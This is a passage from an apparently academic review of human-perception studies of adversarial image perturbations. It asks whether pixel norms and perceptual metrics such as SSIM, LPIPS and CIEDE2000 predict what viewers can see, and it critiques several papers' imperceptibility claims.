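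People who can't see any change can also produce a similar hit rate. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), ten people watched videos and marked the suspicious ones. They marked 32.4% of the videos altered by the paper's own attack, more than the 27.4% of images that Zhao and colleagues' viewers flagged at 8/255. But they also marked 34.2% of the unaltered videos, so d′ was about zero. They were paying attention, because they marked over 80% of the videos altered by two other attacks. A reader comparing only hit rates would wrongly conclude that the 8/255 attack was harder to see than the one in *Illusory Attacks*.

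Redgrave and Czajka also tested clean images, but they report the result only in a chart. Their participants almost never flagged changes of 1/255, and they should have flagged clean images no more often than that. If they flagged at most 20% of the clean images, their 80% hit rate at 8/255 gives a d′ of about 1.7 or more, roughly twice the value for M-Attack-V2. A difference in how willing people were to say "perturbed" therefore probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies.

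The two studies with side-by-side images are harder to interpret, because neither paper mentions any pairs of identical images. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* describes the 35% at 4/255 as chance level because volunteers had three answers to choose from, but this holds only if they picked at random. A volunteer who saw no difference could always answer that the images were the same, which was never correct, and score zero. If nearly all the wrong answers were "the same", the volunteers saw the noise in about a third of the pairs, but if half the wrong answers named the wrong image, they were guessing. The paper doesn't give this breakdown, so its conclusion that changes of 4/255 are "visually indistinguishable in practice" doesn't follow.

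In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) paired each of 80 photographs with itself, with a version altered by a standard iterative attack, and with a version in which the attack changed only visually busy areas. Each of 35 participants saw all 240 pairs for five seconds apiece and answered "identical" or "different". Participants almost always recognised the identical pairs, and they called the standard attack's pairs different more than half the time.

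For the attack on busy areas, participants answered "identical" most of the time, but significantly less often than for truly identical pairs, so they must have noticed at least some of the changes. This contradicts the conclusion by Göpfert and colleagues that people don't perceive these images as different from the originals.

### Why the results differ

Several differences between these studies probably contribute to the gaps in their results, but this is partly guesswork because no study changed one viewing condition at a time while keeping the attack fixed.

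Redgrave and Czajka used two examples of altered images to teach their participants what to look for. Zhao and colleagues told viewers to look for perturbations but don't mention any examples. Göpfert and colleagues remark that people who have seen a number of altered images quickly learn to recognise the typical patterns, so even two examples may have helped. Redgrave and Czajka also showed a higher proportion of altered images, four in five compared with half in Zhao and colleagues' study, and people who keep seeing altered images may become more likely to flag the next image.

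The highest rate at 8/255 comes from a study of single images, although having the original to compare with should make changes easier to see. One likely reason is that Redgrave and Czajka showed every participant all five versions of each photograph, including the clean one, so participants could compare versions from memory. A person checking an unfamiliar image can't do that. The test described in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reduces this problem by showing each altered picture to a given person at only one strength.

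Viewing times in these tests range from a tenth of a second to well over a minute. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, designed perturbations to change the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, then tested whether people could see the perturbations. In about 138,000 trials, fifty online participants saw two images in succession, for 100 milliseconds each, and reported whether the images were completely identical. Half the pairs were identical, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. At an L2 perturbation size of 1, participants were right 51% of the time. On attention checks, which showed two different pictures, they were right 97.4% of the time.

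That is good evidence that people miss this change at a glance, but the change was tiny. An L2 change of size 1, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, alters each value by less than one level. The result is also weak evidence of what people would see if they could study the images. *SSTA* (2023) gave participants 100 seconds per image, a thousand times as long, and let them enlarge it as much as they liked next to the clean version. They still mostly judged the altered images to be the same as the originals, but *SSTA* tests a spatial transformation, so its result can't be carried over to an L∞ limit.

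Image size and display affect how visible changes are. A 32×32 image shown at its original size is a thumbnail on a modern screen, so its noise looks fine. The test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* enlarges every image to 256×256 screen pixels without smoothing, so each pixel of a 32×32 image becomes an 8×8 block and any change to it is much easier to see. The enlarged image is still smaller on a phone than on a desktop monitor. Guo and colleagues had to assume typical monitor sizes and viewing distances to estimate how large their images appeared.

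A laboratory can control the display better. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports a study done in one room on one 27-inch monitor, with practice images beforehand. Even so, 7.4% of the ratings for untouched originals were a 4 or a 5, which evidently meant conspicuous alteration. The six experts in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* accepted 16/255 as imperceptible, but they were judging physical examples, and their verdict may not hold for the same files on a screen.

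The content of the picture also matters. *GreedyFool* (2020) uses a formula for the just-noticeable change at a pixel, in levels out of 255. If I is the brightest value in a small window around the pixel, the threshold is

17(1 − √(I/127)) + 3 for I up to 127

3(I − 127)/128 + 3 for I above 127

The threshold is 20 levels in black areas, falls to 3 at mid-grey, and rises to 6 in white areas. By this formula, a 4-level change is visible only where I is between about 113 and 170. An 8-level change is visible wherever I is above about 63, which covers most of an ordinary daylight photograph. This loosely fits the rise in detection between 4/255 and 8/255 in the table. The formula is about brightness, and an attack that raises red while lowering green changes brightness less than its ε suggests. The formula also leaves out texture, which hides changes. When Göpfert and colleagues moved their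 attack into textured areas, most of their participants' answers changed from "different" to "identical".

Attacks with the same limit can differ considerably in how visible they are. In a second study by Zhao and colleagues, ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all altered at 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack. The two M-Attack versions make smaller changes on average, which explains some of the difference. But AnyAttack and SSA-CWA have nearly the same average L2 size, 0.057 and 0.060 in the paper's units, so the pattern of the changes must matter as well.

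The percentages in this second study only show how the attacks rank. Everyone had to pick 20 of the 40 images, so the four rates had to average 50%. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 therefore doesn't show how many of its images people would have flagged if they had been free to pick any number. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the threshold at which each attack becomes visible, as Sen and colleagues did.

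The network under attack also affects the pattern. Göpfert and colleagues list the network, the data, the attack method and the required confidence in the wrong label among the factors that determine whether people notice a change. Their own attacks continued until Inception v3 assigned 99% confidence to the wrong label, with no effective limit on the size of the change. Their participants' success in detecting the standard attack therefore doesn't show that people would notice changes of 8/255.

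### What a claim of imperceptibility has to specify

Many papers still infer from image metrics that changes are invisible. In its section on the imperceptibility of images protected at 2/255, *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) reports a PSNR of 45.1 dB along with SSIM and LPIPS scores, and attributes the imperceptibility to the protection tool it uses. The conclusion is plausible at such a low limit, since Redgrave and Czajka's participants rarely noticed changes of 1/255, but the metrics alone don't establish it. *RAID*, which doesn't call its own images imperceptible, explains that low LPIPS values support a claim of low measured distortion but don't show whether people can see the change.

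A claim that a change is "imperceptible" can be tested only if the paper states who is looking, for how long, whether they have the original for comparison, and how often they can be right before the claim fails. The paper should also describe the viewers' training and eyesight, and the display. Guo and colleagues come closest to this. They found, in effect, that attentive online participants who see each image for a tenth of a second can't reliably distinguish an L2 change of 1 from no change. Even if viewers can't reliably detect changes on average, nearly everyone may spot them in a few images, which matters if the attacker needs every image to go unnoticed.

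The permitted error rate also needs to be stated as a number, because a small study can miss a difference that exists. *Illusory Attacks* had only ten viewers, so its result doesn't rule out some ability to detect the altered videos. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack as imperceptible only if people's average ratings of altered and real images differ by no more than a stated amount. Testing whether people notice a change doesn't establish whether they still label the image correctly, because a change they miss can still mislead them.

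The acceptable error rate depends on the kind of inspection the attacker is trying to evade. Suppose someone alters 100 of the 50,000 images in a training set, at the 8/255 limit. An inspector with the same hit and false-alarm rates as Zhao and colleagues' viewers would flag about 27 of the altered images and 3,443 clean ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, so looking for the changes would hardly help, even though they wouldn't be invisible. An inspector who can compare a single suspicious picture with its original is much better placed. At the same limit, the volunteers who compared portraits side by side picked out the altered one 60.8% of the time.

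## Do equal pixel norms look equally different?

Changes with equal pixel norms often differ greatly in visibility. Zhao and colleagues showed this for L∞ by comparing four attacks at 16/255, but their comparison did not show whether another norm would have predicted the differences. Sen and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment that could rule out every pixel norm at once.

### One experiment for every norm

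L2 and L∞ belong to a family with one member for each positive number p:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Lp norm approaches L∞ as p grows. The hypothesis under test is that one value of p is right for human vision. For that p, each image has a radius r such that a typical viewer sees no difference when the norm of the change is below r, and sees one when it is r or more. The radius can vary between images, so larger changes can go unnoticed in some images than in others. But within one image, the hypothesis requires that visibility depend only on the norm of the change, not its pattern.

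Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299×299 pixels, and changed each in ten ways. Two of the changes altered a single red value. Two altered 288 red values, scattered at random or grouped around the animal's eyes. Four altered all three colours in 96 scattered pixels, a central rectangle of 8×12 pixels, a central square of 101×101 pixels, or the whole image. The last two followed the directions that the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent had found against Inception v3.

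For each pattern, viewers started from the original photograph and used the arrow keys to strengthen the change until it was just noticeable. They could go back to the original at any point, or give up if they still saw nothing at 128 levels. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks. In each check, a picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and the viewer had to stop within two steps of that point.

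Each of the first eight patterns changes s values by the same amount, a, so its norm is a·s^(1/p). Two patterns with the same s therefore have equal norms exactly when they have the same a, whatever p is. If equal norms look equally different, viewers should start to notice both patterns at the same a. If they don't, every norm in the family fails, and showing this doesn't require knowing the right p or r.

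Equal pixel norms did not look equally different in the cat image. Viewers noticed the 288 scattered red values at a median change of 62 levels and the 288 around the eyes at 37. If the two patterns were equally visible, a difference this large would turn up about once in 100,000 experiments. Equal norms were not equally visible in the panda image either. The median was 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values and 31 for 96 scattered pixels changed in all three colours, which also makes 288 values.

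Another result on the panda is even harder to explain with a norm. Viewers noticed the central square at a median of 6 levels, but the whole-image change only at 9.5. For the same a, the whole-image change is at least as large as the square in every norm, so if a norm predicted visibility, it would be at least as easy to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the outline of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

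### How far off each norm is

The hypothesis is strict, and probably no simple formula would satisfy it exactly, so how far a formula falls short matters more than whether it does. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, shows that an L∞ limit of 8 levels can be too loose for some changes and too strict for others. Viewers noticed the change to the panda along the fast-gradient direction at only 4 levels, so the limit allows visible changes. On the cat, they didn't notice the small central rectangle until 35 levels, but Inception v3 classified the cat as a lynx from 20 levels on. A defender who considers only changes of up to 8 levels would therefore overlook an attack that people wouldn't notice.

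Two of the patterns for the cat image show how the error depends on the choice of p. Viewers noticed the small rectangle at 35 levels and the large square at 12. If a norm matched their perception, it would give both changes the same size.

| Norm | Rectangle, 288 values at 35 levels | Square, 30,603 values at 12 levels | Larger size divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
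| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L∞ | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

L1 and L2 give too much weight to the number of changed values, and L∞ gives it none. The 3-norm lies in between. Sen and colleagues found that its value at the point where viewers noticed the change varied least across all the patterns, but it still fits poorly. The published version scores each norm by dividing the largest median size at that point by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. The 3-norm scored 17.8 for the panda, 11.9 for the macaw and 11.2 for the cat. L∞ scored about 14 on all three, slightly better than the 3-norm on the panda, and L2 scored between 90 and 143.

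These scores make L∞ look better than it is. Viewers could change a value by at most 128 levels, which capped L∞ sizes at 128, while L2 sizes could reach the tens of thousands. The very high L2 scores also come from comparing a change to the whole image with a change to a single value, which about half the viewers never noticed, and few attacks resemble either change.

The study also used only three photographs and ten patterns, which is enough to refute a claim about all images but not to establish a better rule. Every viewer saw the patterns in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results for some patterns more than others. Viewers could switch to the original with one key press, which a real inspector often can't do. Seeing a picture change in place can make a difference easier to notice, while increasing the difference in small steps can make it harder, so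 the thresholds don't transfer directly to other settings.

### Labels and ratings

An earlier study, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), distinguishes two claims. The first is that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that every image that looks similar to the original has a small norm of change. The second is that a small norm is sufficient, meaning that every image with a small norm of change looks similar. Slightly rotated or shifted pictures had already refuted the first claim, so the study tested the second by asking people what they saw in altered images.

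In one study, 399 people, divided into groups, each chose labels for 25 small images. Some groups saw the original images, some saw images altered to fool only a classifier, and some saw images altered by about the same norm to mislead people as well. For digits, a member of the research team made the misleading images by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For CIFAR-10, the attack program lowered the SSIM score, which compares local structure, for the misleading images and raised it for the images meant to fool only the classifier.

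| Images and size of change | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, attack on the classifier only | Correct labels, attack on people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 to 5% of pixels on average (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Digit images show most clearly that perturbations with equal norms can look different. Changing one pixel in twenty can leave a 4 legible or turn it into a 9, and the L0 norm is the same in both cases.

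The CIFAR-10 changes far exceeded current limits. An L2 size of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench limit, and an L∞ size of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, over three times the usual 8. Sharif and colleagues had found no published L2 bound for invisibility and picked 6 by trial. They accept that changes under a lower limit might not mislead people, though the attack might also fail. Their results show that changes with equal norms can have very different effects on the labels people choose, but not that people mislabel images at 8/255. Sen and colleagues add that people notice changes to a normal-sized photograph well before they change their minds about what it shows, so a test of labels misses most of what an inspector could see.

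Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected ratings of visible damage instead. They altered twelve ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, producing 360 images. Eighteen people with normal colour vision compared each image with its original on a calibrated monitor and rated the difference from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". Fezza and colleagues then used a rank correlation, which equals 1 for a perfect match, to compare each measure's ordering of the images with the ordering by average rating.

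L∞ came last of the eighteen measures, at 0.645, while L0 scored 0.915 and L2 scored 0.958. Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable for judging visible changes, but their results support this only for L∞. L2 tied for second with PSNR because the two rank images of the same size identically. Only one measure, built on a model of human vision, scored higher, at 0.973.

L2 did so well here and so badly with Sen and colleagues, while L∞ did the reverse, probably mostly because of the choice of patterns. All six attacks here spread noise over many pixels, so the number of changed values covered a much narrower range than one to 268,203. Four limit the change to each value, but the other two can change a few values a lot, which raises L∞ without doing much visible damage. The strengths also ranged from invisible to very annoying, and a measure that separates ruined pictures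 from clean ones can still be useless near the threshold of visibility. L2 is therefore a fair guide to how much ordinary attack noise damages a picture, but a poor one when the patterns differ in kind.

### Why the pattern matters

A norm measures the size of pixel changes without regard to where they are, what surrounds them or which colours they affect, although people are sensitive to all three.

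Two patterns that change every pixel value by 8 levels are equal in every norm, but they may not be equally visible. Visibility depends partly on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the viewer's field of view. People need the least contrast to see patterns of a few cycles per degree, and more to see much finer or coarser ones. In the study by Fezza and colleagues, viewers sat about seven picture heights from the screen, where a 299-pixel image spans about 8 degrees. At that distance, stripes four pixels wide have between 4 and 5 cycles per degree, close to the most visible range. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 18 cycles per degree and is much harder to see.

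Attacks can be coarse or fine in the same way. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* restricts attacks to coarse patterns, finds that people can see them at 16/255, and therefore questions the L∞ norm. At the other end of the range, very gradual changes are also hard to see. This may partly explain why viewers of the panda tolerated 9.5 levels of the whole-image change but only 4 of the fast-gradient noise. The whole-image change raises dark values and lowers light ones, so it mostly reduces contrast a little and adds few new edges.

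Texture hides changes because a pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern, especially one of similar fineness. This effect is called masking. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) includes two standard tests of it, one with a faint striped patch over stronger stripes of the same frequency and one with a patch over random noise. In a photograph, grass or fur masks noise that would be obvious in a clear sky. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) therefore calculates a separate just-noticeable difference for each pixel, which is larger where the surrounding brightness varies more. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) uses the same idea in an attack, with a perturbation budget that varies by region.

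Colour matters because people see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness. A common approximation for brightness is 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue. Raising all three colours by 8 levels raises brightness by 8. Raising red and blue by 8 and lowering green by 8 lowers it by only about 1.4, although the two changes are again equal in every norm. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020) uses this to make attacks harder to see.

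The approximation may also explain the panda's scattered dots. Changing red by 57.5 levels shifts a pixel's brightness by about 17. Over 288 pixels, the brightness change has an L2 norm of about 290. Changing 96 pixels by 31 levels in all three colours gives about 300. The near match could be a coincidence, since it rests on two medians from one photograph.

Sen and colleagues explain the cat example by attention, because people look at eyes. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the general point that a norm treats all pixels alike, although edges and eye-catching regions matter more to people. But the altered pixels around the cat's eyes were also close together, so they formed a coarser and more visible patch than the scattered ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of clustering.

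### A one-pixel shift

Changes with equal norms can look different, and a change that hardly anyone would notice can have a large norm. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving an image sideways by one pixel, which is subtle to a person but large in any norm for most images.

A 224×224 colour image might have a dark left half at level 50 and a light right half at level 200. Shifting it one pixel to the right, and filling the gap on the left with the same dark colour, turns one column of light pixels dark. This changes 224 × 3 = 672 values by 150 levels each.

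- The L∞ size is 150/255, almost nineteen times the usual limit of 8/255.
- The L2 size is 150 × √672 ÷ 255 = 15.2, while changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives only 12.2.
- The PSNR is 28.1 dB, which is lower, and so nominally worse, than the 30.1 dB for changing every value by 8/255.

A viewer would see the same two halves with the same sharp edge between them. A real photograph has many more edges, so the L2 size of the change would usually be larger still. Sharif and colleagues measured the change in two real 32×32 pictures after a slight rotation and shift. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each picture, and the L∞ size was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

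Raising ε to allow such changes wouldn't help, because an L∞ limit of 150/255 would let the attacker turn the entire image a uniform grey.

### The case for keeping norms

Researchers know most of this and still use norms, for reasons that have little to do with vision.

Stating a perturbation limit as a norm makes a defence's claim precise enough to test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, argue that without a precise statement of what the attacker may do, a defence is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. If a defence claims to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack at 1.4 refutes the claim, but one at 1.6 doesn't. This precision also lets researchers compare results across papers and years. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) tests its ideas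 at 8/255 in L∞, which it calls the most common case for CIFAR, with the same set of attacks that RobustBench uses.

Norms also take little compute, which matters because an attack may have to measure thousands of candidate images. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) used human judgement instead. A program generated small batches of altered images, and a person repeatedly picked the ones closest to the original until the classifier failed. People agreed well with one another, and their choices could differ from the images closest in L1 norm. The method needed about ten questions per image, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would require about 100,000 answers, with a new set for every defence.

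Norms also make proofs possible because they define the allowed changes with a formula. There is no formula for "everything that looks the same to a person", so a proof can't start from it. For a classifier that adds up weighted values, an L∞ limit caps how far an attacker can shift the sum. If the sum is further than that from the threshold where the label changes, no allowed change can alter the label, even one nobody has thought of yet. For neural networks, Salamati and colleagues describe training methods that approximate the full set of outputs the allowed changes can produce.

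A small norm limit also lets a program test millions of perturbed images without a person labelling them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if no change within the limit alters the true class, every allowed image keeps the original's label. Some norms are better than others at keeping the true class fixed. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2 but 0.996 apart in L∞. An L2 limit of 4 would let an attacker turn one into the other, but an L∞ limit of 0.3 would not. This is a good argument for using L∞ on digits, even though L∞ did worst in the ratings of photographs.

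Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits don't match real threats, but argue that they are still a necessary test. A classifier that resists small-norm changes may fail against a realistic attacker, but one that fails against them will "almost certainly" fail against a realistic attacker too. The argument is sound where the real attacker could also make the small change, as when a video pirate who can crop the picture can also add faint noise. It is weaker where the attacker can't set individual pixel values, as with a sticker on a road sign. It also requires a limit small enough to preserve the label. Most participants in the study by Sharif and colleagues mislabeled its hardest images, so a classifier that mislabels them makes the same mistake.

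This argument justifies norms as a test, but it doesn't show that changes inside the limit are invisible or that a defence which passes is secure. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. So far it has carried over poorly. Gilmer and colleagues took the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under the L∞ rules, and altered only the background of each image, more than two pixels away from the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier got every one wrong. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

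*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes the same weakness to small rotations and shifts in classifiers trained against L∞ attacks. Defences can fail even when the attack stays within the same norm. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* found that adversarially trained defences from the 2017 competition were about as vulnerable to coarse patterns as undefended networks.

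Borji concludes that the bound has misled the field, and would allow any change that keeps the true label. That is closer to what people want from a classifier, but someone has to decide whether the label still applies to each altered image. Gilmer and colleagues are more willing to keep norms for basic research, and object mainly when papers present them as a measure of security. They note that many defences trained against small-norm changes make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Such a defence would help an attacker who can submit any picture, because the attacker could try unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong.

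## Do perceptual measures give better limits than pixel norms?

Perceptual measures give better limits than pixel norms for some purposes. They can put noise, small shifts and colour changes on roughly one scale, which pixel norms do badly, and a classifier trained within a perceptual limit can resist a wider range of attacks. But nobody has shown that a limit on any of these measures keeps changes invisible, and the usual perceptual scores match people's judgements of individual images poorly.

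### SSIM, LPIPS and CIEDE2000

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images one small window at a time, often 11×11 pixels. Let μ be the average value in a window, σ² the variance, and σₓᵧ the covariance between the original window x and the altered window y. Then

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat windows, and on the 0-to-255 scale they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

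The SSIM formula partly accounts for masking. Suppose noise moves every value up or down by 8 levels at random, which adds a variance of 64. In a perfectly flat window, SSIM falls to 58.5/122.5, or about 0.48. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 40 levels, the same noise lowers it only to 0.98.

SSIM also does better than PSNR on the half-dark, half-light image from the previous section. Shifting that image by one pixel gives an SSIM of about 0.98, because only the windows near the edge change. Moving every value up or down by 8 levels at random gives an SSIM of about 0.5. PSNR scores the shift as the worse of the two changes.

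LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. At each chosen layer l, the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each of nₗ positions in the picture. A program scales each list to length 1, giving ĝₗ, and computes

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/nₗ) Σ ‖cₗ ⊙ (ĝₗ(x) − ĝₗ(x′))‖₂²

where the inner sum runs over positions and cₗ multiplies each activation by a weight. Zhang, Isola and colleagues, who introduced LPIPS in 2018, fitted the weights to a collection of human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. The result depends on which network does the processing, so an LPIPS value needs the network's name beside it, just as ε needs its norm.

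CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. A program first converts each pixel from red, green and blue to lightness L, chroma C (how vivid the colour is) and hue H. With the formula's adjustable constants at their usual value of 1, the difference is

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)]

The divisors reflect how sensitive people are to each kind of change, and R_T is a correction that matters mainly for blues. The divisor S_C, for example, is 1 + 0.045C̄, where C̄ is the average chroma of the two colours. It equals 1 for greys and 4.6 at a chroma of 80, so the same change in chroma counts less than a quarter as much in a vivid colour as in a grey.

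As a rule of thumb, people can just see a colour difference (ΔE) of about 1 between two large plain patches. Raising all three colour values by 8 levels gives a ΔE of about 2.9 from mid-grey (128) and 1.6 from near-white (240). But the formula compares one pair of colours at a time, so scattered pixels and a solid block with the same colour changes get the same total, although Sen and colleagues found that viewers noticed the block sooner.

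### Holding an attack inside an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm in the attacker's problem with a version of LPIPS. They left out the learned weights and took the square root, so their limit is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε

where φ(x) is one long list of all the scaled activations, each divided by √nₗ. Because of these two differences, their limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 aren't comparable with the LPIPS values that most papers report.

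Their version of projected gradient descent starts from the original image plus a little random noise and repeats four steps.

1. The program computes the gradient of the classifier's error, which is the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for the right one.
2. It looks for the step δ that raises the error most while changing φ by at most a small amount η. For small steps, the change in φ is about Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives, so the condition is ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η. The best step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹ times the gradient.
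3. Computing that inverse would take far too long, so the program approximates the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs to multiply vectors by JᵀJ.
4. It measures d. If d exceeds ε, the program moves the image back inside the limit.

Scaling δ down is enough to bring an image within an L2 limit, but LPIPS doesn't grow in proportion to δ, so the program has to search for a perturbation that meets the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods. One uses ten steps of bisection along the straight line between the altered image and the original to find where it crosses the limit. The other, based on Newton's method, repeatedly moves the image in the direction that reduces the LPIPS distance fastest.

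Under the same limit, the same defended classifier kept 45.2% accuracy when the attack used the halving method for projection and 28.7% when it used Newton's method. A poor projection can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. This can't happen under an L∞ limit, because clipping is an exact projection.

A second attack, called the Lagrangian perceptual attack, lets the image leave the limit during the search but penalises it for doing so. It maximises

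L − λ · max(0, d − ε)

The program starts with λ at 0.01, runs the search, and multiplies λ by ten if the image ends up outside the limit. After five runs, it projects any image still outside back to the limit. This attack is much stronger and left the same classifier with 2.4% accuracy.

Attacks under LPIPS limits also take a lot of computation. With 40 steps and the halving method, the first attack needs 800 forward and 800 backward passes per image when a separate network measures the distance. Ordinary projected gradient descent with 40 steps needs 40 of each.

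The best argument for LPIPS limits comes from adversarial training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on images attacked within an LPIPS limit, then tested it on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack it hadn't seen in training. An image counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all five. The LPIPS-trained classifier got 32.5% right, compared with 12.3% for one trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ attacks.

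The likely reason is that the five attacks produce changes of fairly similar LPIPS size but very different pixel norms. A single L∞ or L2 limit that covered all of them would have to be huge. The LPIPS-trained classifier's broader robustness came with lower accuracy than the L∞-trained classifier had, both on clean images (72.6% versus 81.7%) and under the L∞ attack (45.0% versus 55.7%).

### Do equal LPIPS limits look equally different?

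Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether people notice the changes. Online participants saw an original and an altered image in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and answered "same" or "different". The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three limits each. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

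The table gives the share of altered pairs that participants called different at the two larger limits. L2 sizes are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Attack | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 and 8/255 | 11% | 39% |
| L2, 4.7 and 9.4 | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG's frequency values | 16% | 51% |
| Small displacements of pixels | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 42% | 75% |
| Projected gradient descent in LPIPS, 0.5 and 1 | 9% | 25% |
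| Lagrangian perceptual attack, 0.5 and 1 | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues averaged the LPIPS distance for each attack and limit and compared the averages with these percentages. With AlexNet as the measuring network, the correlation was 0.94. Even an untrained network with random weights gave a higher correlation than L2. They conclude that the changes their limit allows closely approximate the set of changes people can't see.

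That conclusion goes too far. A correlation between averages shows that LPIPS distinguishes mild attack settings from severe ones, across settings where people noticed the changes anywhere from 6% to 75% of the time. But a limit on each image has to identify the visible changes among images from the same attack, and the correlation doesn't show that LPIPS can do this.

The last two rows of the table test the limit more directly, because both attacks had to stay within the same LPIPS distance, measured by the same network. At a limit of 0.5, participants called 27% of the pairs different for the stronger attack and 9% for the weaker one. Some of the gap may arise because the weaker attack doesn't always use the whole limit. But a limit is supposed to hold for any attack that stays within it, and at 0.5 participants called the stronger attack's pairs different over six times as often as identical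 pairs.

Sen and colleagues' experiment with arrow keys also counted against SSIM and distances between network features.

### Colour distance and limits that follow texture

*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used CIEDE2000 to decide where an attack should place its changes. It computed ΔE at every pixel and measured the total change as the L2 norm of those values.

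One of their attacks is Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest successful change, with this colour distance in place of the pixel norm. The other changes the image step by step. Each step increases the classifier's error if the label is still right, and reduces the colour distance if the label is wrong. The attack keeps the successful image with the smallest colour distance.

The resulting changes are larger in RGB values than those of standard attacks but smaller in colour distance, because the program puts them where ΔE grows slowly, such as in vivid colours. This is a sensible way to hide a change, but it sets no fixed limit, and a small total ΔE can still include a few pixels with a large, visible difference. A limit would need a cap on each pixel's ΔE as well as on the total.

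Another approach keeps the L∞ norm but gives every value its own limit:

|δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

where εᵢ is larger in textured areas. As an invented example, εᵢ could be 2 levels plus a fifth of the standard deviation in the surrounding window. A clear sky would then allow about 2 levels, and grass with a standard deviation of 40 would allow 10. The program should compute these limits from the original image, since an attacker who could use the altered one would be able to add noise and thereby earn permission to add more.

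Limits that vary with texture keep most of the practical advantages of a norm. The attacker can still project by clipping each value separately, and robustness proofs still work. For a linear classifier, the most an attacker can shift the weighted sum is Σ|wᵢ|εᵢ, where εᵢ is the limit for value i, instead of εΣ|wᵢ|. Some evidence from viewers also favours these limits, because Göpfert and colleagues' participants missed many more changes when the attack stayed in busy areas.

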